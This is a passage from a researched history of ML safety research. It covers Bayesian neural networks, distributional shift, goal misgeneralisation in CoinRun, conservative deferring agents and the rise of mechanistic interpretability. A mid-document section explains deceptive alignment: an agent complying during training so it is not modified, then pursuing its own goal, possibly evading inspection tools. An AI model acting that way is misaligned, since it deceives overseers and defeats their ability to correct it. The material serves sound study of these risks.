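This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling, which acts on a network's outputs. At $T = 1$ the result is the ordinary posterior. At $T = 0.1$ every observation counts ten times, which is overconfident in Bayesian terms. For example, someone with a flat prior who had seen a coin land once on heads and once on tails would reason as if they had seen ten of each, and the standard deviation of their estimate would fall from 0.22 to 0.10.

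Lowering the temperature nevertheless improved predictions. On CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, the ordinary posterior ($T = 1$) did worse than a single conventionally trained network. Temperatures below 0.1 gave much better accuracy and improved calibration on CIFAR-10. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used some version of this trick, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at $T = 1$.

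Wenzel and colleagues' checks suggested that their sampler was accurate, so poor sampling probably did not explain this result. On artificial data drawn from the model's own prior, $T = 1$ worked best, as theory predicts. This pointed to a mismatch between the model's assumptions and real data. They asked what use a more accurate approximation would be if the true posterior was poor. They also observed that, as of early 2020, no company had publicised using a Bayesian neural network in practice.

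Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, interpreted cold posteriors more sympathetically. People had labelled these datasets carefully, so a second label for the same photograph would add very little information. Standard Bayesian models greatly overestimate the noise in such labels, and lowering the temperature partly corrects this error. A cold posterior may therefore be closer to what a researcher believes.

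### The posterior under corruption

Studying how the true posterior behaves requires samples that are as close to it as possible. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior as if over a landscape and records its positions. With enough steps, these positions become exact samples. The team, which included Wilson, ran the method on 512 of Google's specialised chips. The CIFAR-10 experiment alone took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, so nobody could use the method in a product. The team used it to provide a standard for judging methods that need less computation.

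On familiar data, the results supported the Bayesian case, because the sampled posterior at $T = 1$ had better accuracy and log loss than an ensemble of 50 networks. The team traced most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, the practice of adding flipped or cropped copies of each image. The effect disappeared when they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation. However, Arbel and colleagues reported in 2023 that accounting for augmentation does not remove the effect in every model, and that nobody had fully explained the effect.

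On corrupted photographs, however, the sampled posterior did worse than every other method in the comparison, including variational inference and, at high corruption intensities, a single ordinary network. On the most severely pixelated images, the sampled posterior's accuracy was 44%, against 69% for a single network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues investigated why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021).

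Their explanation is easiest to see with handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are black in every training image. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. If $x_c = 0$ for a corner pixel throughout training, the weight $w_c$ has no effect on any prediction, so the data provide no information about it. With independent priors on the weights,

$$p(w_c \mid D) = p(w_c).$$

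Each sampled network therefore has a random value for $w_c$, which affects the output only when the corner pixel is nonzero. Suppose noise raises 100 such pixels to 0.5 and their weights have a standard deviation of 0.2. The unit's sum then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1$. Averaging many networks does not cancel these changes, because the later computations are not linear. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes $w_c$ to zero, so noise in the corners does not affect the output.

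The same thing happens whenever some combination of pixels never varies in training. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights remains random, and it affects the predictions once noise makes the pixels differ.

The Bayesian network's poor results here were due more to its prior than to Bayesian averaging, because the usual prior makes a large effect from a corner pixel plausible. No training image had a bright corner, so the network had no evidence about what one means, and its samples could reasonably disagree. That uncertainty should at least have protected its log loss, but its log loss was also the worst of the group. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues designed a prior that keeps weights small in directions that the training data do not cover, and it made the networks more robust.

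The two studies support only part of Wilson's argument. As he had suggested, ensembles matched the sampled posterior's predictions more closely than standard variational inference did. But the sampled posterior performed worse than ensembles under corruption, so closeness to the posterior cannot explain why ensembles are robust. A researcher who wanted to do well on the shift benchmarks had little reason to work on better approximations of the posterior unless they also changed the prior.

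The amount of computation Bayesian inference requires pushed research in the same direction. In his Cambridge thesis, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, Antorán Cabiscol (2024) observed that Bayesian inference, unlike ordinary training, does not scale to very large networks and datasets. He considered rebuilding deep learning around Bayesian inference hopeless, and instead developed ways to add uncertainty estimates to networks that others had already trained.

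### Workshops, shared code and the 2016 agendas

By 2019 this research had its own workshop, Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning, held at ICML in Long Beach that June. The organisers invited work on OOD detection, calibration, data corruption, and both "Bayesian and non-Bayesian" networks. The speakers included Hendrycks, Lakshminarayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who had received a Future of Life Institute grant and helped to organise "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" in 2016. Google and DeepMind paid for travel awards. The workshop met again in 2020 and 2021.

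Google also supplied much of the code and other resources that researchers shared. Snoek and Nado described their release of code and predictions as a way to drive future work, and the larger Uncertainty Baselines collection followed. Researchers used such resources to question the leading method as well as to promote it. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), for instance, cites Uncertainty Baselines. Shared code made it cheap to test a new method and easy to compare it with older ones, so a student with a modest budget could make a recognisable contribution.

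The workshop's stated motive overlaps heavily with the 2016 agenda. It covers inputs from outside the training distribution, self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and confident mistakes, including a digit classifier that is highly confident about pictures of cats. But it refers to robustness in "real-world applications", not to AI safety or more capable future systems. The benchmarks were also narrower than what Amodei and colleagues had asked for. They resembled the proposed speech experiment but did not test what a system does after it detects a problem, whether an agent can safely gather more information, or whether anyone can give a statistical assurance about failures in use.

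The 16 kinds of corruption also became a fixed target, a weakness the earlier speech proposal shared. A method that handles blur and digital noise may still fail on images from a hospital's new scanner.

### Monitoring in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

Dan Hendrycks, whose baseline had helped to start this line of work, later presented it as safety research again in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). He wrote the paper with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The new paper divides its agenda into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring includes anomaly detection and calibration, as well as honest outputs and the search for hidden behaviour in models.

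This arrangement gave benchmark researchers a reason to regard their existing work as safety research. It also placed uncertainty next to problems the image benchmarks had never covered, such as concealed backdoors in models. Hendrycks and his co-authors compared problems by how important and neglected they were and how tractable they seemed, and argued that progress would depend on a large and capable research community. Problems with clear scores are a good way to recruit researchers. But Open Philanthropy's request for alignment proposals that year did not include uncertainty among its research directions, so the new agenda did not represent a consensus among people concerned with safety.

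### Whether OOD detectors answer the right question

Since 2016, most out-of-distribution benchmarks have paired two datasets and tested whether a method can tell which one an image comes from, but developers usually want to know whether the model's answer will be wrong.

Suppose a classifier trained on daylight photographs is given 1,000 night photographs and labels 900 correctly. A perfect OOD detector flags all 1,000, so its AUROC is 100%, but a person then has to review 900 correct answers. It also flags none of the classifier's mistakes on daylight photographs, because those images resemble the training data. A score that tracked correctness would flag about 100 of the night photographs and some of the daylight ones, and its AUROC on the benchmark would be mediocre.

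Sebastian Farquhar and Yarin Gal objected in 2022 that "out-of-distribution" covers several situations, including altered versions of familiar images and new classes, and that progress on one may not carry over to the others. Li and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that detectors based on a classifier's outputs or features are designed to answer the wrong question, as in their example of the airplane labelled "dog".

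The choice of datasets can change how hard out-of-distribution (OOD) detection appears. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study, a specialised detector that measures distance from the training data had an AUROC of 0.99 for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers. It scored 0.88 with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images. Hospital records may be harder still. *Trust Issues* (2020) states in its full title that uncertainty estimation "does not enable reliable OOD detection" on tables of medical data.

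The objection is weaker for inputs that have no correct label. A cat-and-dog classifier is wrong about every airplane, so it should flag them all. Detecting unfamiliar inputs can also help an operator notice that conditions have changed, even if the model is still performing well. For ordinary covariate shift, however, calibration on shifted data is much closer than a detection score to what Amodei and colleagues wanted.

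Detection remained unreliable in 2025, when the logit-based methods that Li and colleagues tested accepted most unfamiliar images on average. Temperature scaling has also lasted, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) studies its elementary properties. By then, researchers were also studying the calibration of language models, for which pairs of image datasets are of little use.

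## How alignment researchers redefined the distributional shift problem, from 2018

The image benchmarks measure a classifier's accuracy and whether its confidence falls when it is wrong. A classifier that fails under distributional shift has lost some of its ability to do the task. By 2019, some alignment researchers were more worried about a system that keeps all its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

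### From wrong answers to wrong goals

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave an early and detailed account of this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, with support from MIRI. They pointed out that developers choose a training objective but not the procedure that the trained network ends up running. That procedure might itself search through possible plans for those that score well on some internal objective. Because training only selects for good results on the training data, the internal objective has to match the developers' objective there but may differ elsewhere.

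Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. The agent then earns the same reward whether it learns to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, it may navigate expertly to the red objects. The tank classifier in MIRI's parable, which learned to detect brightness, makes the same kind of mistake, but it only outputs a wrong label, while an agent can make and carry out plans.

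Hubinger and colleagues expected wrong objectives to be common, because many objectives fit the training data and some will be simpler than the intended one or take less computation to pursue. They compared this to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but left them caring about food and pain. Caring about pain directly takes less computation, because a child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. They offered the comparison as an illustration, not as proof about neural networks.

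Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, dropped the assumption about internal search. They defined goal misgeneralisation as a case where a model in a new setting keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went in a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, although its inputs included its own past reward. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck would usually lose it few points, whereas skilfully following the wrong partner led to a large negative score.

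Shah and colleagues at DeepMind treated goal misgeneralisation as one part of the distributional shift problem described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Other researchers kept a broader view of how shift relates to safety. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) relates different causes of shift to security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy" (wider access to AI research), and has no category for wrong goals.

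### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin earns the only reward and ends the level. A program generates as many levels as researchers want, so they can check whether an agent has learned a general skill or memorised particular levels.

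In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, each with the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a script that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. Shah and colleagues also found that an agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.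 But Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

Langosco and colleagues also tested which goal the agents had learned. They made the wall at the end of the level passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. But the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The part that chose actions had therefore learned a different wrong goal from the critic.

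Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to largely fix it. But developers can only do this if they know which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues imagined a scheduling assistant that was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic and learned to book restaurants regardless of its user's preferences. Few developers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

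A different training objective might help when training includes revealing cases but only rarely. Suppose one level in 1,000 has the coin in the middle. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so training on average reward does little to correct it. But its regret on that level, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets, can be the whole value of the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In experiments on simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the minimax regret policy.

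### What uncertainty estimates can detect in CoinRun

An agent can be well calibrated and still run confidently past the moved coin. Suppose it reports a 90% chance of reaching the end of each level and reaches it 90% of the time, on new levels as well as old ones. Its confidence is calibrated for reaching the end, but as an estimate of the chance of collecting the coin, 90% is far too high on the new levels. Calibration under shift, as Amodei and colleagues wanted it, would therefore exclude this failure in principle. But to measure that calibration, developers would need to know the rewards in the new levels, and they usually don't.

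An ideal Bayesian learner would stay uncertain about the goal. Let $D$ be the training data, and compare the hypothesis that reward comes from the coin with the hypothesis that it comes from reaching the end:

$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid D)}{P(\text{end} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{coin})}{P(D \mid \text{end})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})} = \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}.$$

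Both hypotheses predict the same reward on every training level, so training on 100,000 levels doesn't change the odds between them. If the learner began at 50–50, it would still be at 50–50 when it met a coin in the middle of a level. The two hypotheses would then imply different moves, and the learner could ask for help.

A deep ensemble gives this warning only if its members have learned different goals. Suppose each of five networks independently has a 30% chance of learning to seek the coin. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$, and it would disagree with the others near the coin. If each network's chance is 1%, the figure falls to about 5%. Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong behaviour in training runs from different random starts, so the members of an ordinary ensemble would probably agree on running past the coin.

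Ensembles may do better on failures of competence. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) reports that in CoinRun, five-agent ensembles had catastrophes, such as falling into lava, about as often as a single agent. But when the agents had trained on only ten levels, the spread of their value estimates helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead. Those agents had too little data to learn what was dangerous, which is ordinary epistemic uncertainty.

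Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, directly tested whether uncertainty could prevent goal misgeneralisation. They let an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end hand control to an expert agent whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's action probabilities, including the largest probability and the entropy, on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved.

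Help improved the results, but the agent usually asked for it too late. It rarely asked near the coin and mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended. Asking equally often but at random moments worked better than any of the five measures, probably because it brought in the expert earlier. An anomaly detector based on the agent's internal activations did only about as well as random requests.

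To find out how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The one given the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The one given only the original agent's activations called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, and seemed to be responding to ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the activations probably did not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, no uncertainty measure based on those activations could have detected that the coin had moved.

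Armstrong and colleagues had more success by looking for rival goals. Their method compared the training data with images, but no rewards, from 50 new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could then choose between them by picking one of two pictures, which supplied one bit of information. After further training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%.

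This is good evidence that disagreement between plausible goals can be useful when a method is designed to produce it. But the claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. The agent still failed on more than a quarter of levels and had to train in the new environment, and the company Aligned AI kept its method proprietary.

### The argument for looking inside the model

The case for interpretability that grew out of this work has four premises:

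1. Training rewards a system for its outputs, and several goals can lead to the same outputs on the training data.
2. Developers cannot test every situation in which those goals would lead to different behaviour.
3. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can be confident, so its uncertainty may give no warning.
4. The system's internal computation determines which goal it will pursue.

The conclusion is that developers who want to find a wrong goal before it does harm should examine that computation.

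CoinRun supports the first and third premises well. The conclusion also requires tools that can read a goal from a network, and it doesn't rule out other remedies, such as more varied training or a better way of generating rival hypotheses. The missing coin is also a difficulty for interpretability, because a researcher inspecting the agent would have to notice that something was absent, which is much easier for someone who already suspects the coin.

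The argument is stronger for a system that behaves well only while people are testing it. Hubinger and colleagues called this behavior deceptive alignment and gave three conditions for it. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, be able to model the fact that training selects it for a different objective, and expect the threat of modification to end.

They illustrated it with an agent on a small grid. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the developers will correct it only during the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its objective to A, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. An agent that understood this would achieve more of its own objective by doing what the developers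 want during training.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to detect unfamiliar conditions so that it could become more cautious. A deceptive system would instead look for signs of a change because they might mean training was over and it could safely stop cooperating. Making it better at detecting shifts could therefore make it more dangerous. Its answers could also be perfectly calibrated on every test. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the underlying problem was the system's objective and that the shift only revealed it.

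All this was hypothetical in 2019, and the conditions require systems much more capable than CoinRun agents. Shah and colleagues nevertheless expected the worst failures to come from systems that actively mislead people. They saw a particular use for interpretability here, because such a system must contain some information about what its designers intended, and an inspector might find it. They also warned that training against the inspector's tools might produce a system whose deception the tools can't detect. Hubinger and colleagues similarly worried that whatever searches the network for problems might have to be better at finding them than the network is at hiding them.

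### Agents that defer when hypotheses disagree

Shah and colleagues listed representing uncertainty among the possible remedies. They suggested that a system could use a Bayesian neural network or an ensemble to represent every function that fits the training data, and defer to people when those functions disagree. Besides the resources this would take, they saw two problems. A system that acts only when all the functions agree may be too cautious to be useful, and one that averages them depends heavily on its prior.

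Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already worked out a version that lies between these two. Their agent keeps a probability for each of many models of the world, including the rewards. It ranks the models from most to least probable and takes them in order until their total probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. It then picks the policy whose value is highest in the worst case:

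$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models it has taken and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true.

The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. To decide whether to defer, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

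Suppose such an agent plays CoinRun and assigns 70% probability to "reward comes from the end of the level" and 30% to "reward comes from the coin". With $\beta = 0.6$, the more probable model is enough by itself, so the agent may run past the coin. With $\beta = 0.9$, it must consider both models. Running past the coin earns nothing if the coin is the goal, and taking the coin ends the level, which earns nothing if the end is the goal. Every policy is worth zero in the worst case, so the agent asks the mentor.

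Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls towards zero. They also proved that, for any event in a chosen class, a sufficiently high $\beta$ makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause that event. Designers do not have to specify the event in advance, so the guarantee covers disasters that nobody has thought of, although the mentor might still cause one.

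These results assume that the true model of the world and the mentor's true policy are both among those the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter could make the assumption about the world model nearly harmless by including every model that a computer could in principle run, but then nobody could compute the agent's beliefs exactly. They hoped that practical approximations would keep the useful properties, but the likely approximations use neural networks, which could also misgeneralise. The theory also describes how to build a new kind of agent, and doesn't provide a way to check whether an existing network has the wrong goal.

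In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023), Yoshua Bengio proposed using Bayesian posteriors to obtain numerical guarantees of safety. He later wrote in a post that the stakes were high enough to concentrate on approaches that offer the strongest possible guarantees. In 2024 he, Cohen and others developed the idea into bounds on the probability that an action causes harm, and in 2025 they proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. Developers could use it to check a separate agent's proposed actions and block the risky ones.

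The simplest form of the bound considers a set $T$ of plausible theories about the world. If the true theory $\tau^*$ is in the set, then for any action $a$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in T} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau).$$

For example, suppose one theory has a 95% probability and gives a 0.1% chance that an action will cause harm, while another has a 5% probability and gives a 40% chance. The average risk is about 2.1%, so a system that blocked actions with an average risk above 5% would allow this one. The bound is 40%, so a cautious system that applied the same threshold to the bound would block it.

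The bound fails if the true theory is missing from $T$. If $T$ is very large, some theory will predict harm from almost any action, and the system will block nearly everything. Someone also has to define harm in a form the system can evaluate. The practical difficulty is again computation, because a neural network that estimates these probabilities could be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Developers would then need another way to check the network, and an obvious one is to look inside it. The Bayesian proposals therefore answer the claim that estimating uncertainty cannot help with wrong goals, but they do not make interpretability unnecessary.

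### Open Philanthropy's 2021 call

Funders had meanwhile begun to organise grants around the new problem. Open Philanthropy's request for alignment proposals in 2021 offered up to $1 million per project over two years. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran it, described four ways in which training a large network on human feedback could fail:

- **Inadequate human feedback:** people cannot evaluate very complex behaviour well enough to reward the right things.
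- **Deceiving human evaluators:** during training, a system behaves in ways that look good to people but have bad consequences.
- **Competent misgeneralisation:** a system trained with good rewards keeps its abilities in a new context but pursues an undesirable objective.
- **Deceptive misgeneralisation:** a system behaves well throughout training so that developers will deploy it, and then pursues its own objective.

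Distributional shift was still central to this list, since two of the four failures appear only outside the training distribution. But the list omits the main worry of 2016, a model that is simply wrong and overconfident in its wrong answers.

The call then invited work in four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. The first direction included measuring "misgeneralized policies". In its case for interpretability, the call referred explicitly to competent misgeneralisation and said that understanding a network's mechanisms could help ensure that it would not pursue undesirable objectives in contexts missing from its training data. No direction was devoted to uncertainty, and every applicant had to explain how the project would help with the listed failures or otherwise reduce the chance of people losing control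 to AI.

Chris Olah wrote the description of the interpretability direction that Bergal and Beckstead published as *Interpretability* (2021). Five years earlier he had co-written the agenda that had a single line on transparency. He now argued that testing and human feedback could deal with safety problems that developers anticipate, but that there was much less of a plan for problems nobody thinks to test for. Software engineers find such problems partly by reading code, and he hoped researchers could learn to read networks the same way. He acknowledged that the largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a modern language model.

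Open Philanthropy announced the results in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (April 2022). It recommended grants totalling $14,459,002, about twice what the Future of Life Institute had awarded in 2015. The recipients under truthful and honest AI included Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had helped organise a "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" workshop in 2016, and David Blei of Columbia University, a leading Bayesian statistician. The announcement does not describe Blei's project, so his grant is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted Bayesian methods.

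### A doctoral student's question in January 2022

While the call was still open, Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Bayesian machine learning, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether his field mattered for alignment (mariushobbhahn, 2022, *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?*). He had chosen the field because he thought it was relevant to safety, but now thought it probably was not.

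Hobbhahn gave three reasons. He expected transformative AI to come from very large networks, which take a lot of computation to make Bayesian, and he thought the resulting uncertainty estimates were still poor. Bayesian versions of new systems usually appeared years after the originals. He also doubted that estimating uncertainty addressed the main problem, since measuring a system's misalignment would not reduce it.

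Sebastian Farquhar, an Oxford researcher, replied that he had started his doctorate for the same reason and shared the doubts. Later that year, he and Yarin Gal criticised the loose use of "out-of-distribution". In his reply, Farquhar warned against assuming that future AI would resemble the latest large models. He thought probability theory still described how to learn correctly from evidence, and said that many feared failures of advanced AI involve generalising in dangerous ways. He was also wary of calling ensembles non-Bayesian, and tentatively agreed with much of Andrew Gordon Wilson's argument that they approximate a Bayesian average.

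Another researcher, who still worked on Bayesian methods, agreed that the existing approximations worked badly. He thought the field had mostly tested them on large datasets and pure prediction, where they were least needed, and that they would matter more when data were scarce and a system had to make decisions. Another commenter noted that some alignment proposals depend on confidence thresholds to avoid catastrophic errors, and that an explicit prior could help a system learn human values.

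Hobbhahn's point about cost was strong, and even the Bayesian researchers largely accepted it. His third reason is weaker than it seems, because it also applies to interpretability. Finding a wrong goal inside a network does not correct it either, though developers may then know what to correct or decide not to deploy the system. Hobbhahn later collected the answers in an overview, *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety*, where he wrote that less than 1% of the alignment community should work on the subject.

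## How mechanistic interpretability became a separate field, 2015 to 2025

In 2015, the year before he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Chris Olah compared neural networks to programs in a functional language. Over the next decade, he and a growing group of colleagues tried to read trained networks as if they were code. Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the 2016 agenda and later led the AI company Anthropic, recalled that most people had long thought this impossible. He credited Olah with one of the first systematic attempts.

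### From feature visualisation to circuits

Olah began with what individual units in a network respond to. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which he wrote with two colleagues for the online journal Distill, explains how to find out by optimisation. A researcher starts from random noise, keeps the network's weights fixed, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation $a_i$ of a chosen unit:

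$$x^* = \arg\max_x a_i(x).$$

The result is an image of whatever activates that unit most. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier also called InceptionV1, the images for early units showed edges, and those for later units showed textures, patterns and then parts of objects, according to Google Research's announcement of the article.

The main alternative was attribution, which tries to identify the parts of an input that led to an output. Saliency maps do this for images, and by 2020 many researchers distrusted them. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that replacing a network's weights with random numbers left some popular maps looking much the same. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he has since confirmed he wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps.

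Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the Circuits thread, a series of Distill articles from OpenAI. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that networks are built from understandable features, each of which is a direction in a layer's activations. If $a$ lists the activations of the neurons and $d$ is the direction, the strength of the feature is

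$$d \cdot a = \sum_i d_i a_i.$$

When $d$ is 1 for one neuron and 0 for the rest, the feature is that neuron. The second claim was that weights connect features into circuits that people can also understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence for this was only anecdotal, such as curve detectors found in four vision models.

Curve detectors were their best-supported example. These neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing as the next started. The weights also supported this interpretation. Each detector receives input from cruder curve detectors through a five-by-five grid of weights, and the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The researchers then set all the weights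 by hand to match their explanation, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) extended this analysis to the 50,000-parameter circuit that Olah mentioned in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Olah estimated in the same call that people had reverse engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons.

Olah and colleagues also chose an unusual standard of evidence. They preferred to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. They admitted that such claims cover far less than a model's overall behaviour. Other researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, or user studies. The standard Olah and colleagues chose gave newcomers no score to beat, at a time when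 researchers studying uncertainty were organising their work around shared scores.

The biggest obstacle was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. The researchers also found a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread this car feature across neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this arrangement superposition and suspected that it let the network store more features than it had neurons.

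### Induction heads

Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic and switched from studying image models to studying language models. According to a timeline by Wiegreffe (2024), they started the Transformer Circuits thread on its own website in December 2021 and published a report on induction heads in March 2022.

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the sequence A B A, two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict B:

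1. At the position of B, a head in an early layer looks one place back and stores the information that the previous token was A.
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer searches for a position that carries this information, and finds B.
3. The induction head copies B forward, which raises the model's score for B as the next token.

The search in the second step uses softmax. If the match scores for the three positions are 0, 4 and 0, the head gives B's position a weight of

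$$\frac{e^4}{e^0 + e^4 + e^0} \approx 0.96,$$

so almost everything it copies comes from B. The procedure doesn't depend on what A and B are, so a model can use it to complete a surname it has never seen before, as long as the full name appeared earlier in the text.

A model needs at least two layers to do this, because the second step uses the result of the first. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 models through training and found induction heads only in those with more than one layer. The heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers also tested this link by disabling heads in small models, but for large models their evidence was mostly the timing.

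### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a component causes a behaviour. A researcher runs the model on A B A and saves its activations, then runs it on C B A, where the last token has not appeared before and the model has no reason to predict B. During the second run, she replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If $s$ is the model's score for B, the share of the original behaviour that this restores is

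$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{C B A}}}{s_{\text{A B A}} - s_{\text{C B A}}}.$$

Suppose the score is 5 on A B A and 1 on C B A, and the second score rises to 4.2 when she patches the early head's output at B's position. The patch restores $3.2/4 = 80\%$ of the difference. The explanation predicts this because the patch gives the induction head the information that A came before B.

Kevin Wang and colleagues used a version of this method in 2022 on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". They traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which alone kept 87% of its preference for the right name. The explanation was unusually complete for a language model, but it covered only one kind of sentence in a small model.

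Patching shows that a component matters for the difference between two prompts, but not what the component computes. It can also miss components whose function others can take over. A patched network contains a mixture of activations that real text might never produce, so the test involves a kind of distributional shift.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied superposition in networks small enough to draw. When a network had to store five rarely present features in two numbers, training arranged the features in evenly spaced directions, like the corners of a pentagon.

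Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. A feature of strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction. Along that same direction, a neighbouring feature of equal strength gives $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, and either of the other two gives $-0.81$. If the network subtracts 0.31 and replaces negative numbers with zero, the result is 0.69 when only the first feature is present and 0 when any other single feature is. But if both neighbours are present without it, the result is $0.31 + 0.31 - 0.31 = 0.31$, a false positive. Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together, as Olah and colleagues had suggested for cars and dogs.

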